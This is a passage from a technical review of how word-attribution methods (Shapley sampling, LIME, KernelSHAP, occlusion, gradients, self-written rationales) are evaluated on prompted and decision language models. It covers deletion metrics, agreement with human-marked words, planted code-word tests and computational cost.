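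The label words also compete for probability with the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, "negative" 0.05 and everything else 0.05, and after a deletion these become 0.54, 0.03 and 0.43. The deletion has only made the model less likely to answer with a label, since "positive" is still 18 times as likely as "negative". Comprehensiveness is nevertheless 0.36, which would normally count as a good result. If the probability of "positive" is divided by the total for the two labels, it is 0.947 both before and after the deletion, so comprehensiveness is zero.

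Prompted models can answer outside the label set when a text's words are removed. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three models to classify food recall notices by type of hazard, then masked the notices completely. In 83% of cases, Llama 3 8B replied that the text was missing. Gemma 2B always answered "biological". It had already given that answer for 30% of the original notices, so no ranking of the words could have changed more than 70% of its labels. A deletion curve for a prompted model therefore depends partly on such default answers.

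### How the instruction competes with the text

The instruction also affects the output, so it can receive part of the attribution. Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "positive". "Superb" raises the probability of the answer "positive" by 0.30, but only if the instruction asks for a sentiment label. The word "positive" raises it by 0.20 with or without the instruction, because the model tends to repeat words from its input. If every shortened text keeps the instruction, the Shapley values are 0.30 for "superb" and 0.20 for "positive". If the method can also remove the instruction, the 0.30 is split equally between "superb" and the instruction. "Superb" then gets 0.15 and ranks below "positive".

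Neither result is wrong, since the model needs the instruction to answer. But a person who wants a rationale usually wants to know which words of the review led to the label, given the instruction, so the instruction should stay fixed. Discarding the instruction's score afterwards is not enough, because "superb" would still have a score of 0.15.

Zhou, Adel and colleagues rescale attention weights so that those on the text to be classified sum to 1. This preserves the words' ranking but hides how much attention went to the instruction. If the text receives 2% of the total attention, its top word looks just as important as it would if the text received 98%.

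Chat models also add tokens, such as markers for the beginning of the text or the start of a turn. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) found that attribution favoured these structural and formatting tokens and ranked the begin-of-text token highest. The newest version of their paper covers Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, with layer-wise relevance propagation as the main attribution method.

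A high score for the begin-of-text token may be correct, because the model may work badly without it. But the token can't be evidence about a particular review. In a decoder-only model, the type behind most chatbots, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so the first position has the same internal vectors for every text. Excluding such tokens before choosing the top $k$ keeps them from taking up places in the rationale.

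Punctuation inside the text is harder to dismiss. Randl and colleagues note that gradient and attention methods often score it highly, and that it matters for understanding language even when it has little to do with the task. A full stop can also carry information about the sentence before it. Zhou, Adel and colleagues similarly observed in their error analysis that attention seemed to concentrate a sentence's information in one token.

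### Attention, integrated gradients and Shapley sampling

Zhou, Adel and colleagues compared attention, integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling on Vicuna and RoBERTa-large. They used only 100 test texts from e-SNLI and 100 from a set of sentiment-labelled tweets, because attribution on a large model takes a lot of computation. Vicuna's prompt included eight labelled examples. RoBERTa filled in a blank after the text, as in "It was ___", and the researchers used the eight examples to adjust its bias terms, a small part of its weights.

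Human agreement is average precision, and faithfulness is the area under Atanasova and colleagues' masking curve, divided by the largest possible area.

| Dataset | Model | Agreement: attention | Agreement: integrated gradients | Agreement: Shapley | Faithfulness: attention | Faithfulness: integrated gradients | Faithfulness: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | RoBERTa | 0.56 | **0.57** | 0.56 | 0.02 | **0.00** | 0.01 |
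| | Vicuna | 0.47 | 0.57 | **0.59** | 0.07 | 0.06 | **0.02** |
| e-SNLI | RoBERTa | **0.53** | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.22 | **0.09** | 0.11 |
| | Vicuna | 0.43 | 0.51 | **0.55** | 0.02 | 0.05 | **0.00** |

Lower faithfulness values are better. The values appear to be differences from the area for the human-marked words, as in the paper's main figure. The area itself could not be 0.00, because it includes performance on the unmasked texts.

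The paper concludes that Shapley value sampling consistently outperforms the other two methods. It leads in all four comparisons on Vicuna but in none of the four on RoBERTa, where it has the worst human agreement on e-SNLI. The paper's main analysis supports the claim better. Averaged over three encoders, three prompting methods and several training sets, Shapley sampling has significantly higher human agreement on both datasets. But this RoBERTa model was the best-performing individual model in that analysis, so a developer who picked it would have had no reason to prefer Shapley sampling.

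The Vicuna ranking is also less decisive than it looks. Shapley sampling leads integrated gradients on human agreement by 0.02 and 0.04, with 100 texts and no error bars. Random scores reach 0.436 on the tweets and 0.476 on e-SNLI, where attention does worse than random and the best method is only 0.07 above it. The clearest result is that attention matches the marked words poorly on Vicuna. Zhou, Adel and colleagues suggest that larger models encode more context, including tokens irrelevant to the prediction.

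The number of training examples also affected how well attributions matched human marks. In the main analysis, the researchers trained encoders with either a prompt or an ordinary classification output. They used six amounts of data, from eight examples to the full sets of 11,931 tweets and 549,367 sentence pairs. With the two smallest amounts, the prompted models' attributions matched human marks significantly better than the ordinary classifiers' did. As the data grew, the order reversed, though the difference was not significant with the two largest amounts.

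Zhou, Adel and colleagues think prompted models learn the task faster. If so, the gap on small training sets comes mainly from the models, because an attribution method cannot find relevant words that a half-trained classifier doesn't use. With Shapley sampling, however, explanations were more faithful for ordinary fine-tuned models than for prompted ones at every training size.

### Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP on small decision models

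Julien Delaunay's November 2026 audit, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, covers decision models, which avoid the problem of stray output tokens. A decision model receives a text and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer in one forward pass. The audit includes five open-weight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, all fine-tuned from the language model Qwen3.5. Its main comparison of attribution methods uses only the smallest, Tev1-0.8B, on 100 inputs from e-SNLI and a set of synthetic patient descriptions.

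The table gives the deletion scores when the test deletes words outright. Each dataset has a three-way question and a yes/no question. "Log-odds" is a version of KernelSHAP that explains $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$ instead of the probability $p$.

| Measure | Dataset and question | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, log-odds | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | e-SNLI, three-way | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | **0.664** | 0.195 |
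| | e-SNLI, yes/no | 0.466 | **0.569** | 0.563 | 0.497 | 0.156 |
| | Patients, three-way | 0.433 | **0.464** | 0.453 | 0.446 | 0.056 |
| | Patients, yes/no | 0.382 | **0.455** | 0.422 | 0.445 | 0.052 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | e-SNLI, three-way | 0.277 | 0.289 | **0.260** | 0.287 | 0.528 |
| | e-SNLI, yes/no | 0.207 | 0.222 | **0.203** | 0.220 | 0.343 |
| | Patients, three-way | 0.059 | -0.022 | **-0.065** | -0.053 | 0.393 |
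| | Patients, yes/no | 0.013 | -0.096 | -0.108 | **-0.124** | 0.366 |

KernelSHAP beats occlusion on both scores in all four settings. According to the audit's text, LIME and the log-odds version do too, but both have slightly worse sufficiency than occlusion on e-SNLI. All the methods do far better than random scores, and the choice between LIME and KernelSHAP makes little difference.

Occlusion has the best possible comprehensiveness for one-word rationales, so it must lose its lead on the longer ones.

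The methods rank differently on agreement with people. On e-SNLI, 59.1% of occlusion's top words for the three-way question were among the words that at least two annotators had marked, compared with 57.5% for LIME, 56.5% for KernelSHAP and 21.6% for random scores. The comparison covers only texts that the model classified correctly. Occlusion also matched people best on the patient descriptions, although it had the lowest comprehensiveness.

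Delaunay used planted rules to test the weakness of occlusion directly. The question included a rule to treat a routine patient note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The methods removed words only from the note, leaving the question intact. The table shows the share of code words among each method's top words, where the number of top words equals the number of code words. It pools the cases in which four models, with up to 9 billion parameters, followed the rule.

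| Rule | Cases | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Either of two | 28 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Any of three | 28 | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
| Both of two | 26 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.231 |

Occlusion fails when one code word can replace another, as it did with "superb" and "moving". LIME also fails when three code words can replace one another, probably because it gives most weight to texts with few words missing, which usually still contain a code word. KernelSHAP also gives high weight to nearly empty texts, where a single code word can decide the label.

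Unlike the earlier planted shortcuts, these planted rules provide overlapping evidence, but the 28 cases in the third row come from only 12 test notes, repeated across models and questions. This small sample may also be why random scores find 40.5% of the code words in that row and none in the row above.

The audit also repeated the deletion test, replacing each removed word with a mask string. On the three-way e-SNLI question, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584 while the random baseline rose from 0.195 to 0.297, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.46 to 0.29. BERT was pretrained with mask tokens, but decoder-only models were not, so the string itself seems to disturb their predictions. Masking words instead of deleting them, as Hase and colleagues' tests suggest for BERT, may therefore be wrong for these models.

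### Computation and access to the weights

The time a perturbation method takes depends on how much text the model generates for each shortened input. Delaunay's KernelSHAP used up to 512 shortened texts per explanation. This took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the fast decision models, with parallel requests and cached results for repeated texts. On Gemma4-8B, a general language model, it took about 15 seconds when the software read only the probabilities of the first output token, and between 4 and 41 minutes when the model had to generate a structured answer or reason step by step.

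Using fewer samples would take less compute but give less reliable rankings. On ten inputs, Delaunay compared each method's ranking at a smaller budget with its own ranking at 1,024 samples. For the three-way question, Spearman's correlation at 512 samples was 0.84 for KernelSHAP and 0.79 for LIME. At 128 samples, it was 0.67 for KernelSHAP and 0.62 for LIME.

Long prompts require more computation, since each run may have to process the instruction and examples as well as the text. With a decoder-only model, the software can compute any part of the prompt that comes before the text once and reuse the result, but after every deletion the model has to reprocess an instruction that follows the text.

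Gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation need fewer runs of the model but require access to its weights, because they work backwards through its layers. Attention weights are also internal, and commercial interfaces do not normally return them. Randl and colleagues left out larger models available only through such interfaces because computing the scores required modifying the models' code.

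LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion need only the label's probability, but some interfaces return just the generated text. The developer can then record whether the label changes, but deleting one word rarely changes it, so occlusion would give most words a score of zero. Randomly sampling 20 answers to the same prompt gives an estimate of the probability with a standard error of up to 0.11, but takes 20 times as many queries.

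These constraints have kept most comparisons to small models. Randl and colleagues computed gradients for models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Brandl and Eberle used models with 7 to 12 billion. Delaunay's attribution results stop at 9 billion, although the audit includes a 27-billion-parameter model. That model took almost two seconds per question, so 512 questions in sequence would take about 17 minutes. Heyen and colleagues tested fine-tuned classifiers with at most 304 million parameters, so their results do not show how LIME would behave on these larger models.

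### Rationales the models write themselves

A developer without access to a model's weights or probabilities can ask it which words led to its answer. The reply may not describe how the model chose the label, so it needs the same tests as an attribution.

Randl and colleagues compared such self-written rationales with gradient × input, attention multiplied by its gradient, and an inverted-gradient method of their own. They used 200 food recall notices and 200 short excerpts from film reviews, and asked each model for as many phrases as people had marked. On the recall notices, the self-written rationales and gradient × input correlated with the human annotations. On the film reviews, none of the three attribution methods correlated with them. The self-written rationales for the reviews sometimes matched the marked words exactly and sometimes missed them entirely.

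They tested faithfulness by masking a fifth of the tokens at a time and checking whether the label changed. On the recall notices, the self-written rationales, the human marks and the inverted gradient gave the most faithful rankings, even though the inverted gradient had no clear correlation with the human marks. On the film reviews, the self-written rationales were about as faithful as the attribution methods.

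However, the test is coarse. A recall notice averages 95 characters, perhaps 20 tokens, so the first step masks about four tokens. A method gets the same result at that step whether it ranks the name of the hazard first or fourth. The models were also weak at this task, with a macro F1 of 0.30 to 0.36.

Randl and colleagues conclude that self-written rationales are faithful because they imitate human judgement, which happens to be faithful on these tasks. *Mind the Gap* (Randl et al., 2025), a follow-up with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, describes these rationales as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. Such a guess could fail when a developer most needs an explanation, such as when the model relies on a shortcut that no person would mention. Neither study tested this by planting a shortcut.

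Brandl and Eberle don't show whether self-written or attribution rationales agree better with human marks. They report Cohen's kappa with those marks only for the self-written rationales. They also plot deletion curves for two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient × input. Attribution that favours formatting tokens would presumably have a low kappa, but removing those tokens before scoring might change the result.

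Another test is whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to altered questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses other language models as readers and compares attribution scores put into words with rationales the models write themselves. When two readers, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, judged the same 1,204 examples, they made identical predictions for 53% of the step-by-step rationales but only 29 to 36% of the attribution explanations. Rankings that place attribution below self-written text therefore depend partly on the choice of reader.

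A model can also rewrite a text to change the label it would assign, and the words it alters can serve as a rationale. A developer can check the rewrite by running it through the model. In tests by Randl and colleagues, 94% of Llama 3 8B's rewrites of film reviews changed its label, but only 29% of its rewrites of recall notices did. The recall rewrites often failed because the model replaced "salmonella" with another hazard from the same class, such as "e. coli". *Mind the Gap* samples several rewrites and keeps one that changes the label, a method that was 16 times faster than SHAP on average.

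*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often made edits that changed their own decisions. Prompts that guided the model with a rationale made the edits look better, because they were smaller and closer to the words people had marked, but also made them less faithful.
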